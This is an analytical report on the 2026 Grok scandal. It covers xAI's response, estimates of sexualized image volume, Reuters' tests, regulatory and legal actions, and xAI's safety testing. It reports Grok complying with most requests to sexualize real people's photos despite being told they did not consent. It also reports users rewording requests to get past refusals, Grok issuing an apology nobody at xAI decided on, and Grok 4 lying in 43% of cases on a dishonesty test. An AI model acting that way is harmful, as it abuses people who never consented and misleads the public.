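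xAI said nothing for days. Many people nevertheless believed that it had apologised, because @grok posted that it deeply regretted making a sexualized image of two girls. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that Grok had generated this apology at a user's request. No one at the company had necessarily read it, let alone decided to make amends.

Musk responded on 3 January by warning that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences" as people who uploaded it. The comparison leaves out xAI's role. Someone who uploads an illegal picture already has it, but here xAI's software made the picture and published it from xAI's account. The warning also did not cover images that were degrading but legal. NBC News reports that xAI did not at first change the product.

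On 8 January (some accounts say the 9th), X limited image generation by the @grok account to paying users. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics, reports that verified accounts made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The limit could therefore have cut the volume by more than three-quarters. Critics accused X of charging for abuse instead of stopping it. X could have replied that paying customers are easier to trace, but that argument works only if the company also forbids the conduct and punishes it. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that non-subscribers could still edit pictures and digitally undress people.

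On 14 January, X went further and announced that the @grok account would no longer edit images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis" for any user, anywhere in the world. X and xAI also promised to stop people from generating such images in places where they are illegal, according to Futurism. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users of the separate Grok app in the United States could still make them after the announcement.

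Virginia's attorney general, who sued SpaceX in November 2026, argues that the provocation was deliberate. His complaint says that for these companies, "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* reports. SpaceX's AI subsidiary says it tightened its protections promptly when it learned of the misuse.

The evidence supports something between these positions. xAI wanted Grok to make sexual images and relaxed its own rules to allow it. Nobody has shown that it wanted users to sexualize strangers, let alone children. But this is the clearest case so far of xAI tolerating a scandal it could have prevented. The Swift deepfakes, the viral post in June and the warnings from X's own staff had made such use foreseeable, and the company acted only after an international outcry.

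### People who never used Grok

A woman whose photograph Grok has altered can delete her own account, but the picture will still exist, with her face in it, where her colleagues or children may find it. Grok's antisemitic posts, such as those praising Hitler, can also badly upset people, but readers can close the app, and the posts don't single them out individually.

For the AI Forensics report *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person summoning Grok hadn't written the original post. People therefore mostly used the bot on other people's posts, but the figures don't measure how many edits were unwelcome, because they include ordinary questions as well as image requests.

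Bouchaud also examined 20,000 images that Grok made in the same week for about 8,500 users. Only 6% showed a public figure whom Google's Gemini model could identify. The rest probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers, who have no press office and may never find out about the picture. One woman who did find out wrote to the person responsible, telling them to "immediately delete this."

Defenders of permissive chatbots can fairly point out that people have always mocked the powerful with unflattering pictures, and a cartoon of a prime minister in a swimsuit is legitimate satire. But this doesn't justify posting a realistic, sexual picture of a private person under her own holiday photograph. Saying that everyone knows the picture is fake is also a weak defence, because the user has still turned her body into public entertainment without asking her. For this reason, AI Forensics argues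 that fake images can do real harm.

Consent also separates this scandal from Grok's companions and its ruder jokes. Subscribers who want a chatbot without limits can accept offensive replies for themselves, but only the woman pictured can consent to a sexual image of herself.

The violent sexual fantasies Grok wrote in July 2025 were also about an identifiable person, the commentator Will Stancil, who hadn't asked for any of it. But he was one of a few victims in an episode that consisted mostly of hateful remarks about groups, whereas nearly every request in the January 2026 undressing scandal was about a particular person.

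The usual argument that fear of scandal keeps chatbot makers careful is weaker here, because the customers were often the ones asking for the pictures, and the person harmed was not a subscriber who could respond by cancelling.

### How researchers estimated three million images

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online abuse. It estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images on X between 29 December and 8 January.

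Grok posted about 4.6 million images in those 11 days. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 and, using an AI-assisted process, classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as photorealistic and sexualized. It applied that share to the total to estimate 3,002,712 such images, a figure that The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats. CCDH judged that 101 of the sampled images probably showed sexualized children, which scales up to 23,338 across all the images.

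The results have no error range, but the sampling error is easy to work out. If the sample was truly random, chance would move the 65% by less than one percentage point in either direction, so the total would be between about 2.97 and 3.03 million. The estimate for children is much less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because it depends on only 101 images.

Classification errors matter more than sampling error. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95% for its process, a measure that reflects both harmless images wrongly flagged and sexualized images missed. The true total would be about 2.7 million if all the errors were false alarms, and about 3.3 million if all were misses. The real figure probably lies between these two, provided the process worked as well on the sample as it did in CCDH's tests.

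The definition of "sexualized" matters even more. Conger and colleagues report that CCDH counted an image if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. So the 3 million includes plain bikini pictures as well as much cruder ones. According to the Romanian site itmania.ro, CCDH also didn't examine the requests or separate edited photographs from images that Grok made from text alone. It therefore couldn't say how many of the pictures lacked the subject's consent, and the 3 million figure isn't a count of nonconsensual images. Some of the pictures showed imaginary people, and others showed users who, like Musk, had asked for a picture of themselves.

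CCDH isn't a neutral party, since Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. But other researchers counted separately and also found enormous numbers of sexualized images.

| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January | 25 December to 1 January |
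| What they counted | Sexualized men, women and children | Sexualized women | People in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million in 11 days | At least 1.8 million in nine days | None |

In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images that showed people in minimal attire showed women. Women in minimal attire therefore appeared in about 43% of the whole sample, close to the New York Times figure of at least 41% for sexualized women. The Times chose methods that would give a low estimate. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher on deepfakes, calculated a much higher share, with 85% of Grok's images sexualized, according to TechSpot. The share depends on the definition and the dates, but each of these counts implies that sexualized pictures were a large part of Grok's output.

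### Musk's "literally zero"

On 14 January Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." This statement and CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children could both be true, though news reports often present them as contradictory.

Musk's statement concerned nudity, while CCDH's definition included underwear, swimwear and sexual poses. Grok usually refused nudity on X but allowed revealing clothes, so an image could appear in CCDH's count without contradicting Musk. He was also describing only what he knew. A chief executive doesn't see millions of images, so his statement could be true even if Grok had made nude images he hadn't seen.

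So the statement could be accurate and still not address the complaint, because few critics had based it on nudity. A sexualized picture of a clothed child is abusive, and Ars Technica notes that such images could count as child sexual abuse material in the United States.

There is also reason to doubt the stronger claim that no naked images existed. CCDH studied only what Grok posted on X. AI Forensics looked at about 2,000 user conversations with Grok outside the public threads and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The group gave some of the material to French authorities because it suspected the people depicted were minors. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British group that tracks child abuse images, also reported criminal imagery that online users said they had made with Grok. Neither report is conclusive, since age is hard to judge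 in a generated picture and users can lie about which tool they used, but Musk offered no search or audit to counter them.

In the same period he said that Grok would "refuse to produce anything illegal" and that unexpected results might come from "adversarial hacking". Hacking may explain some of the worst images but not most of them, because AI Forensics found that Grok had responded to simple requests.

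### Did the restrictions work?

On X, the restrictions quickly cut the share of sexualized images. About half of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed people in minimal attire in late December, but fewer than 10% did by 13 and 14 January. Limiting the feature to subscribers would explain a fall in the number of images, but it doesn't readily explain a fall in the sexualized share, unless subscribers had quite different tastes from other users. So xAI had probably begun blocking requests before it announced the stricter rules.

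Grok's other services were slower to change. Shortly after the limit to paying users, Horvath of NBC News reported that the reply bot seemed to have stopped making sexualized deepfakes, but the Grok app, the website and the Grok tab inside X would still remove people's clothes in images. In early February, Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) called the new safeguards "flimsy".

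Reuters ran the most informative test, described in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters, six men and three women, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told Grok the person in the picture hadn't consented. They sometimes added that the person was vulnerable, or that they meant to use the image to degrade that person.

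In mid-January Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests for sexualised images, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, it had been warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In late January it complied with 29 of 43, or 67%, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The lower rate may not mean much. If Grok hadn't changed, chance would still produce a gap that wide about one time in ten, and Reuters couldn't say what had caused the drop.

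The comparison with other chatbots is much stronger evidence. Reuters put identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time, so blocking these requests was technically possible. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok produced neither, so the test doesn't show how Grok would have handled such requests. xAI repeatedly answered Reuters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

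In April 2026 NBC News searched X and found dozens of sexualized images and videos, posted in the previous month, of real people, many of them pop stars or actors. None of the women was naked and none appeared to be a minor. Grok was ignoring or refusing many of the requests it received in public, and the number of deepfakes seemed to have fallen sharply since January. Users who still got results did so by asking less directly.

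xAI asked to review NBC's findings, and by the next day most of the images had disappeared from X. X then said that it strictly prohibited people from using its tools to undress anyone, and listed safeguards that included prompt filters and continuous monitoring of public use. But the reporters had found the images without difficulty through X's own search function, so that monitoring can't have been very thorough.

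Reuters tested how often Grok would comply with a harmful request, while NBC looked at what had ended up in public. The amount of public material can fall because Grok refuses more often, because fewer people ask, or because they ask in private. Outsiders can see very little of what happens in private. The Internet Watch Foundation told NBC that its analysts couldn't search for criminal material behind Grok's paywall.

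xAI has argued in a Dutch court that it can't stop all abuse of its tools. That is true of any image generator, and determined users did keep changing their tactics. It's a good answer to some of what NBC found. It is a poor answer to Reuters, whose reporters announced the lack of consent in plain English and still got their pictures.

### Spicy mode since the scandal

xAI has kept selling image generation. It launched a new version with more precise editing tools in August 2026, according to iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026). The company doesn't appear to have announced an end to Spicy mode, and SpaceX still listed it as a business risk when it prepared to sell shares that year.

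Grok's official rules now treat real and imaginary people differently. In January Musk said that with adult settings on in the United States, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as an R-rated film might. X's safety team stated on 23 November that Grok's protections are designed to block explicit images of minors or real people. Automated classifiers check every request before Grok makes an image and every result afterwards, according to Pulso's *X refuerza medidas contra deepfakes sexuales de menores en Grok* (2026). Pulso's account of the statement doesn't mention Spicy mode.

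This rule is sensible in principle, since an imaginary adult can't be humiliated, but enforcing it is harder. A classifier can detect a naked adult in a picture, but nothing in the picture proves that she is invented. It may recognise a film star but not somebody's neighbour. The surest safeguard is to refuse to sexualise any photograph a user uploads, because it usually shows someone real. X promised roughly that for the reply bot in January 2026, but didn't apply it to the app worldwide.

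The rule was still failing in June. WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found that dozens led to sexualized images and videos, some made without the subject's consent. The posts were undated, so some may have predated the restrictions, but users had shared some of the links on X only days before.

In its November statement, X also said it had acted "immediately" when malicious users found ways to abuse Grok Imagine early in the year. In fact, Musk was joking about the images on 31 December, and X did not announce its block until 14 January. Grok generated several million pictures in those two weeks.

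xAI may also have a lot to lose by becoming stricter. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, reported an estimate that "NSFW uses", meaning sexual or otherwise explicit ones, made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Traffic isn't revenue, and much of this use may involve only companions and imaginary people. But if the estimate is even roughly right, sexual content had become Grok's main use by the middle of 2026.

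## What governments, courts and app stores did

Most of the people Grok undressed in images couldn't put pressure on xAI by cancelling a subscription, but governments and courts could impose bans, fines and damages. By early December 2026, authorities in the EU, Britain and France had not reached a decision about Grok, and the first American states had only just sued. But Grok had already changed, and some of the changes are hard to explain without outside pressure.

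### Blocks and the App Store

On 9 July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, religious values and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey. The order had little to do with Grok's praise of Hitler, which shocked people elsewhere that week, and it fits Musk's complaint that governments restrict speech to protect the powerful. xAI was already deleting posts and promising to ban hate speech, so the order may have changed only what Turkish users could see.

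In January 2026 Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans over the sexualized images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*. A ban works quickly because a government only has to instruct internet providers, but it also takes the service away from lawful users. CBS News' *X office in France searched as Paris prosecutor summons Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the British government warned X could face a nationwide ban if it didn't block the editing tool.

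Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Most iPhone owners can install apps only from that store, so removal would have immediately cut off many new customers without a court case. Apple's dealings with developers are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell what it demanded or how much xAI changed in response.

### The European Union's investigation

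The European Commission opened an investigation into Grok on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to look for and reduce serious risks in their services. The Commission is examining whether X did this and whether it submitted a special risk report before adding Grok's features (Sigmalive, *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*). X could be fined up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. The Commission only has to show that X made its service riskier without checking properly, and doesn't have to decide who is to blame for a particular image.

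Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, finds that X did very little to check for risks. X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that X should have included Grok because of the links between X and xAI. X could argue that another company's chatbot was outside the scope of the reports, but that argument would be weak after March 2025, when xAI bought X.

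She was writing on 3 December 2026, when the investigation had been open for more than ten months without a decision. She worries that regulators who can't act over child abuse images will do even worse with disputed material such as disinformation. The delay may not mean much, though, because an earlier investigation of X, opened in December 2023, took two years to produce its first fine.

The Commission imposed that €120 million fine over X's blue checkmarks, advertising records and treatment of researchers, not over Grok's output. The rest of the earlier investigation continued, and in January 2026 the Commission extended it to X's shift to a Grok-based system for recommending posts, as The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports. The decision to fine X could also matter for Grok's images. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About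 How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that the Commission addressed it to X's parent company, X.AI Holdings, and to Musk personally, treating them as one provider. If the Commission reasons the same way about Grok, Musk can't confine liability to a subsidiary in Dublin.

Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X has challenged the fine in court, and that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support the challenge. A large fine over Grok would therefore also cause a dispute with the US government.

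Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a separate inquiry into the images in February 2026, under EU privacy law. A photograph of an identifiable woman is her personal data, regardless of who asks a chatbot to alter it. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover. The commission doesn't appear to have announced a decision.

### Ofcom and the restrictions for British users

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, acted faster, contacting X on 5 January 2026 and giving it until 9 January to explain itself. On 8 January, X limited image generation by the @grok account to paying users. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, protect users from it and remove it quickly.

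Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In the worst cases, it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from a site, or to have the site blocked.

The Act treats an AI image shared on a social network as user-generated content, so the platform has the same duties as it would for a photograph. But the Act doesn't cover every chatbot that people use in private. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if its users can't interact with one another, it doesn't search several websites and it can't generate pornography. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app.

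Ofcom nevertheless negotiated changes. In an update on 14 October 2026, it said that Grok's maker had stopped people with British internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornography through the app's image generator. The company had also stopped companions such as Ani from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. Ofcom also found that some pornography on X was reaching users who hadn't proved their age, and X fixed the problem.

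Ofcom also says that in January the company restricted the app so that people couldn't generate images of real people in clothes such as bikinis. That claim is less certain, because late that month CBS News found that the app would still make such edits in Britain, the United States and the EU. The company may have added the restriction after the test, or added one that didn't work well.

By October Ofcom had gathered most of its evidence but had not issued even a provisional decision. It had still secured several changes to Grok. Those changes were in part of a service that Ofcom said it couldn't fully investigate.

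### The criminal investigation in Paris

French prosecutors are investigating possible crimes, some of which carry prison sentences. They began in January 2025, before any of Grok's major scandals, after complaints about biased algorithms on X. In November they expanded the investigation to include complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors, and denial of crimes against humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images* (2026) reports that Grok had written in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Grok later wrote that the answer was wrong.

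In January 2026, French prosecutors added sexual deepfakes to their investigation. The offence carries a maximum penalty of two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

Police searched X's Paris office in early February. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for voluntary interviews on 20 April. Musk didn't appear, but the investigation could continue without him. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced that investigating judges had taken over. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the office had asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. In France this status means judges see serious evidence against a suspect, but it isn't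 a conviction.

The judges don't appear to have granted that request by December. According to Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, Johanna Brousse, who leads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk's formal investigation in a book of her own due out in September. Musk has described the inquiry as politically motivated. Brousse's campaigning against him in a book makes that claim easier to believe, even if her evidence is good.

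Some of the evidence concerns X's child protection. In 2025 X replaced a detection tool called SAFER with one it built itself. Between June and October, X's reports of suspected child abuse images relating to France fell by 81.4%, according to Deccan Herald's *X probe*. The size and timing of the fall make it reasonable to suspect weaker detection, though there could also have been fewer images to report.

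In March, French prosecutors told American authorities that the uproar over Grok's deepfakes "may have been deliberately orchestrated" to raise the value of X and xAI. This is the strongest official support for the view that xAI seeks provocation. SpaceX bought xAI in February and listed its own shares in June, so Musk would have gained from a higher price. But the prosecutors don't seem to have published any evidence of a plan, and a scandal that led to bans and investigations could just as easily have frightened investors. Musk welcomed a report that the US Justice Department had refused to help the French.

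### American states and cities

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January 2026. Two days later he ordered xAI to stop creating or helping to create nonconsensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, and gave it five days to explain what it was doing. Bonta cited state laws on deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business practices (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The order took the form of a cease-and-desist letter, a formal warning that a lawsuit may follow. California had not sued over the images by late November.

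A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general also wrote to xAI early in the year. They wanted it to remove existing nonconsensual, sexually explicit images, punish offenders and let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their pictures. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* acknowledges that xAI's recent measures appeared to have reduced the volume of these images, but the signatories wanted proof that the measures would last. Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico signed the letter and later sued, and they can now cite it as a warning to xAI.

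Baltimore sued xAI on 24 March under its consumer protection law. Its lawyers said it was the largest city to have done so (Stempel, 2026, *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’*).

On 23 November Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. Both argue that Musk's companies misled consumers about Grok's safety. Virginia alleges that X's statements in January about its new restrictions were false because users could still make the images through the separate app and website. It also alleges that limiting image tools to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable".

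Some of Virginia's evidence comes from Grok's system prompts, which xAI had begun publishing to regain trust after the "white genocide" replies. In them, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. If xAI had kept the prompts secret, Virginia's lawyers might have taken much longer to obtain these lines.

Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as one violation. A thousand violations would cost $2.5 million, a negligible sum for SpaceX, while a million would cost $2.5 billion. The state also wants the companies to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

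The company, by then called SpaceXSI, said that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent" and that people who try to create it should be prosecuted.

### New Mexico's argument about foreseeable harm

New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with his companies, on 1 December. The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualized images of its residents, both adults and children, without their consent. It is seeking a permanent injunction, the companies' profits from the alleged conduct and $5,000 for each wilful violation of its Unfair Practices Act, according to Anews. Its other claims include exploiting children's data, unjust enrichment and practising law and medicine without a licence.

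Attorney General Raúl Torrez accuses the companies of exposing "children and families to foreseeable harm". Foreseeability matters because a manufacturer isn't usually responsible for every crime a customer commits with its product. It is easier to hold the manufacturer responsible if it could have foreseen the crime and failed to take reasonable precautions. To collect the penalties, the state must also show that the violations were wilful, so it needs evidence of what the companies knew.

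As part of its case, New Mexico alleges that xAI advertised Grok's ability to make "spicy" content that other widely available models prohibited. The state argues that xAI therefore knew that its rivals saw a danger in such content and that customers would come to Grok for it.

The state also alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok tended to produce such material, even when no one asked for it. Management allegedly dismissed the warnings and then updated the model to increase that tendency, as Infobae's *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026) reports.

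The advertising is weaker evidence than the warnings. A company that sells sexual images of imaginary adults can foresee that people will make such images, but that doesn't show it expected them to digitally undress a real child. The warnings could show that it did, if they were about real people and reached someone who could act on them. The Washington Post's interviews with former staff support part of New Mexico's account, but the state will need documents or named witnesses to prove it.

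New Mexico also alleges that Grok produces more explicit images than most outside tests found. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) quotes an example in which a user replies to a woman's photograph and asks @grok to put her in a transparent bikini. The state alleges that Grok then posts what looks like a real nude photograph, "no matter how young that individual is". Researchers generally found that the reply bot refused full nudity but allowed revealing clothes. No court has yet tested the example or the state's other allegations.

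### Whose output is it?

These American cases raise, more sharply than any earlier technology has, the question of whether a man who asks Grok to undress a woman has made the picture himself with xAI's tool or xAI has made it for him.

The answer matters because Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that somebody else provided. If a user uploads a nude photograph to X, the victim generally can't sue X as though it had published the picture itself. But the protection doesn't cover material that the company helped to create.

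xAI's public position puts the responsibility on users. They choose the photograph, type the request and break the company's rules when they ask for something illegal. People don't usually blame the maker of a photo editor for what a customer does with it.

The comparison to a photo editor is weak because a photo editor's user does most of the work. A Grok user supplies one sentence and a picture of a clothed woman, and Grok generates the body that makes the new picture offensive. On X, the result also appears under Grok's name. In a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court ruled that a website loses its Section 230 protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Grok seems to do that. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said they don't think it covers generative AI. xAI's critics therefore have the stronger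 argument, though the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question.

Consumer protection claims let the states partly avoid the question of who made the pictures, because a company's statement that its product is safe is plainly its own. But these laws concern deception, and a woman who has never used Grok can't easily say that its advertising deceived her.

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She alleges that Grok made sexual images of her, some from photographs of her as a child, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). By late November SpaceX faced more than a dozen private suits in the United States.

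In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing over sexual images of herself. The company argues there that obviously fictional AI content can't violate anyone's right to privacy, according to Boursorama's *La Virginie et l'Oregon poursuivent SpaceX d'Elon Musk*. This defence would apply no matter who made the images. It is less persuasive because Grok's users often asked for realistic images of real people.

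xAI has also tried to make a user pay. On 14 July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to make sexual images of adults and children. Police had arrested him in February, and the criminal case was pending. xAI wants damages, a lifetime ban and the cost of defending itself against any of his victims who sue, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026). The company sued an Arkansas photographer in August over images that he allegedly made from pictures of his young clients.

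xAI has a reasonable case against such users. By its own account, the South Carolina man opened accounts under false identities and reworded his requests when Grok refused them, and xAI's reports to a child protection centre led to his arrest. It says that it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 such reports, which led to at least 244 arrests. But a user's guilt doesn't make xAI innocent, since two parties can share responsibility for the same image. The complaint also includes an awkward detail. The alleged activity continued until at least 18 February, according to IBTimes UK's *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM*, more than a month after X and xAI had announced their restrictions.

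A free-speech defence would take xAI in nearly the opposite direction. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a state law on AI discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports that xAI called developing a model an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment, and argued that the state couldn't force it to change its training data and system prompts. xAI could object to New Mexico's injunction on similar grounds. Sexual images of imaginary adults and cruel satire of politicians are mostly legal. If developers were liable for any foreseeable misuse, their safest course would be to block all such material, including what adults have a right to make.

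The free-speech objection is serious, but it doesn't cover the worst allegations. The First Amendment doesn't protect deceptive advertising. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography in 2002, but mainly because no real child was involved. Several federal appeals courts have since refused to protect sexual images made from photographs of real children, so New Mexico's claim that Grok depicted actual children in the state matters legally. A narrow order about real people would probably survive a free-speech challenge more easily than a general ban on "spicy" content.

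The free-speech argument could also weaken xAI's other defence. The more firmly xAI insists that Grok's answers express the company's own views, the harder it is to call them somebody else's content. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and so fell outside Section 230. xAI could reply that designing a model is expression, while each picture belongs to the user who requested it. That position is coherent, but a court would have to accept that the model's designer contributes nothing material to its pictures.

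### Which pressures changed Grok?

A restriction that follows an official demand may have had another cause. In the first half of January 2026, xAI faced angry victims, journalists, two national bans, a British threat and new investigations. Any of these, alone or together, might have prompted the limits of 8 and 14 January.

The British restrictions are better evidence that regulators influenced xAI, because they apply only to people with British internet addresses. Pressure from Ofcom would explain that limit, while worldwide outrage or a change of heart at xAI would not. xAI's promise in January to block revealing images of real people in places where such images are illegal also suggests that it was responding to the law.

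| Date | Body | Instrument | Observed change in Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Turkish court | Order blocking some posts | None clearly due to the order |
| January 2026 | Malaysia and Indonesia | Temporary bans | On 14 January X announced a worldwide limit on edits by @grok |
| From 5 January 2026 | Ofcom | Demand for an explanation, then a formal investigation | Image generation by @grok limited to subscribers on 8 January; restrictions on pornography and companions for British users by October |
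| 14 and 16 January 2026 | California | Investigation, then a cease-and-desist letter | X's worldwide limit came on the day the investigation opened; the app still undressed people late that month |
| 26 January 2026 | European Commission | DSA investigation | None known |
| Early 2026 | 35 attorneys general | Joint letter | Volume of images had already fallen |
| 2026 | Apple | Reported threat to remove the app | Unknown |
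| February to May 2026 | Paris prosecutors | Search, summons and judicial investigation | None known |
| 24 March 2026 | Baltimore | Consumer protection suit | None known |
| 23 November 2026 | Virginia and Oregon | Consumer protection suits | Too early to tell |
| 1 December 2026 | New Mexico | Suit against Musk and his companies | Too early to tell |

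## Safety staff, testing and published commitments at xAI

The fear of scandal that makes chatbots over-cautious also leads developers to build filters, train their models to refuse some requests and hire people to attack those models. Much of this work helps prevent worse harms, because a filter for racist jokes and a filter for nerve gas recipes work in much the same way. If xAI worries less about scandal, it may have less reason to build the filter for nerve gas recipes.

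A company that has stopped policing rudeness could also have more time for severe risks. It can put its best people on the risks of weapons, hacking and models that escape human control, as many critics of over-refusal think every developer should. If xAI had done this, one would expect early and thorough tests, strict limits and a strong safety team, however crude the jokes. Late tests, loose limits and a small team would suggest that it had neglected severe risks along with rudeness.

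### The missing system card for Grok 4

Leading AI developers usually release a new model with a system card or model card that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one. According to Fortune (2025), the company claimed to have evaluated the model internally but gave no details, and it did not answer when the magazine asked whether a card existed.

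Researchers at rival companies publicly objected to the release. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless", as Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reports. Boaz Barak of OpenAI joked that even DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with weak safeguards, sometimes requires a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its rules), implying that Grok 4 didn't. OpenAI and Google had also released models before publishing the cards, but they had usually published something in the end.

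xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the model's release, though some of its results would have been useful at the time of release. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version, while human experts average about 22%. xAI said it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons. With its safeguards on, Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, even when the testers used jailbreaks.

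xAI had therefore done real testing by August. But it tested the versions that customers were using then, so the results don't show which safeguards Grok 4 had in July. The company also admitted in the card that earlier generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". Those models had been on sale, which makes this a case of missing work and not just missing paperwork.

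Many of Grok 4's safeguards also depended on its system prompt. xAI found that the model refused far more harmful requests when the prompt included the refusal policy. This improvement was quick and easy to make, but it relied on the system prompt to defend against serious crime, and the prompt had already failed twice that year, once through an unauthorized change and once through a careless update. By 2026 xAI was training the refusal policy into the model itself, which is more robust.

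### The limits in xAI's safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's public plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, xAI signed commitments that called for one. Its February 2025 draft left the limit for a virology test as "X%", with 15% as an example (xAI, 2025). According to *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in a post that the draft covered only future models "not currently in development". xAI did not publish its promised revision on time.

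The finished framework, dated 20 August (xAI, 2025), improved on the draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists xAI among only twelve developers with such a policy. xAI also set two numerical limits. A year later, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Anthropic to replace vague limits with numerical ones.

One limit concerned weapons and required Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI wrote with the biosecurity group SecureBio. This is sensible to measure, but neither the Grok 4 card nor the next year's Grok 4.20 card gives a score for it, so readers can't tell from them whether the models passed.

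The other limit required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public test. The tester puts a model in a situation where lying would help it, asks separately what it believes, and counts a lie if the two answers conflict. Grok 4's rate was 43%, according to the model card published with the same date. The model xAI was already selling therefore met the limit, and a later model could have lied more often and still passed.

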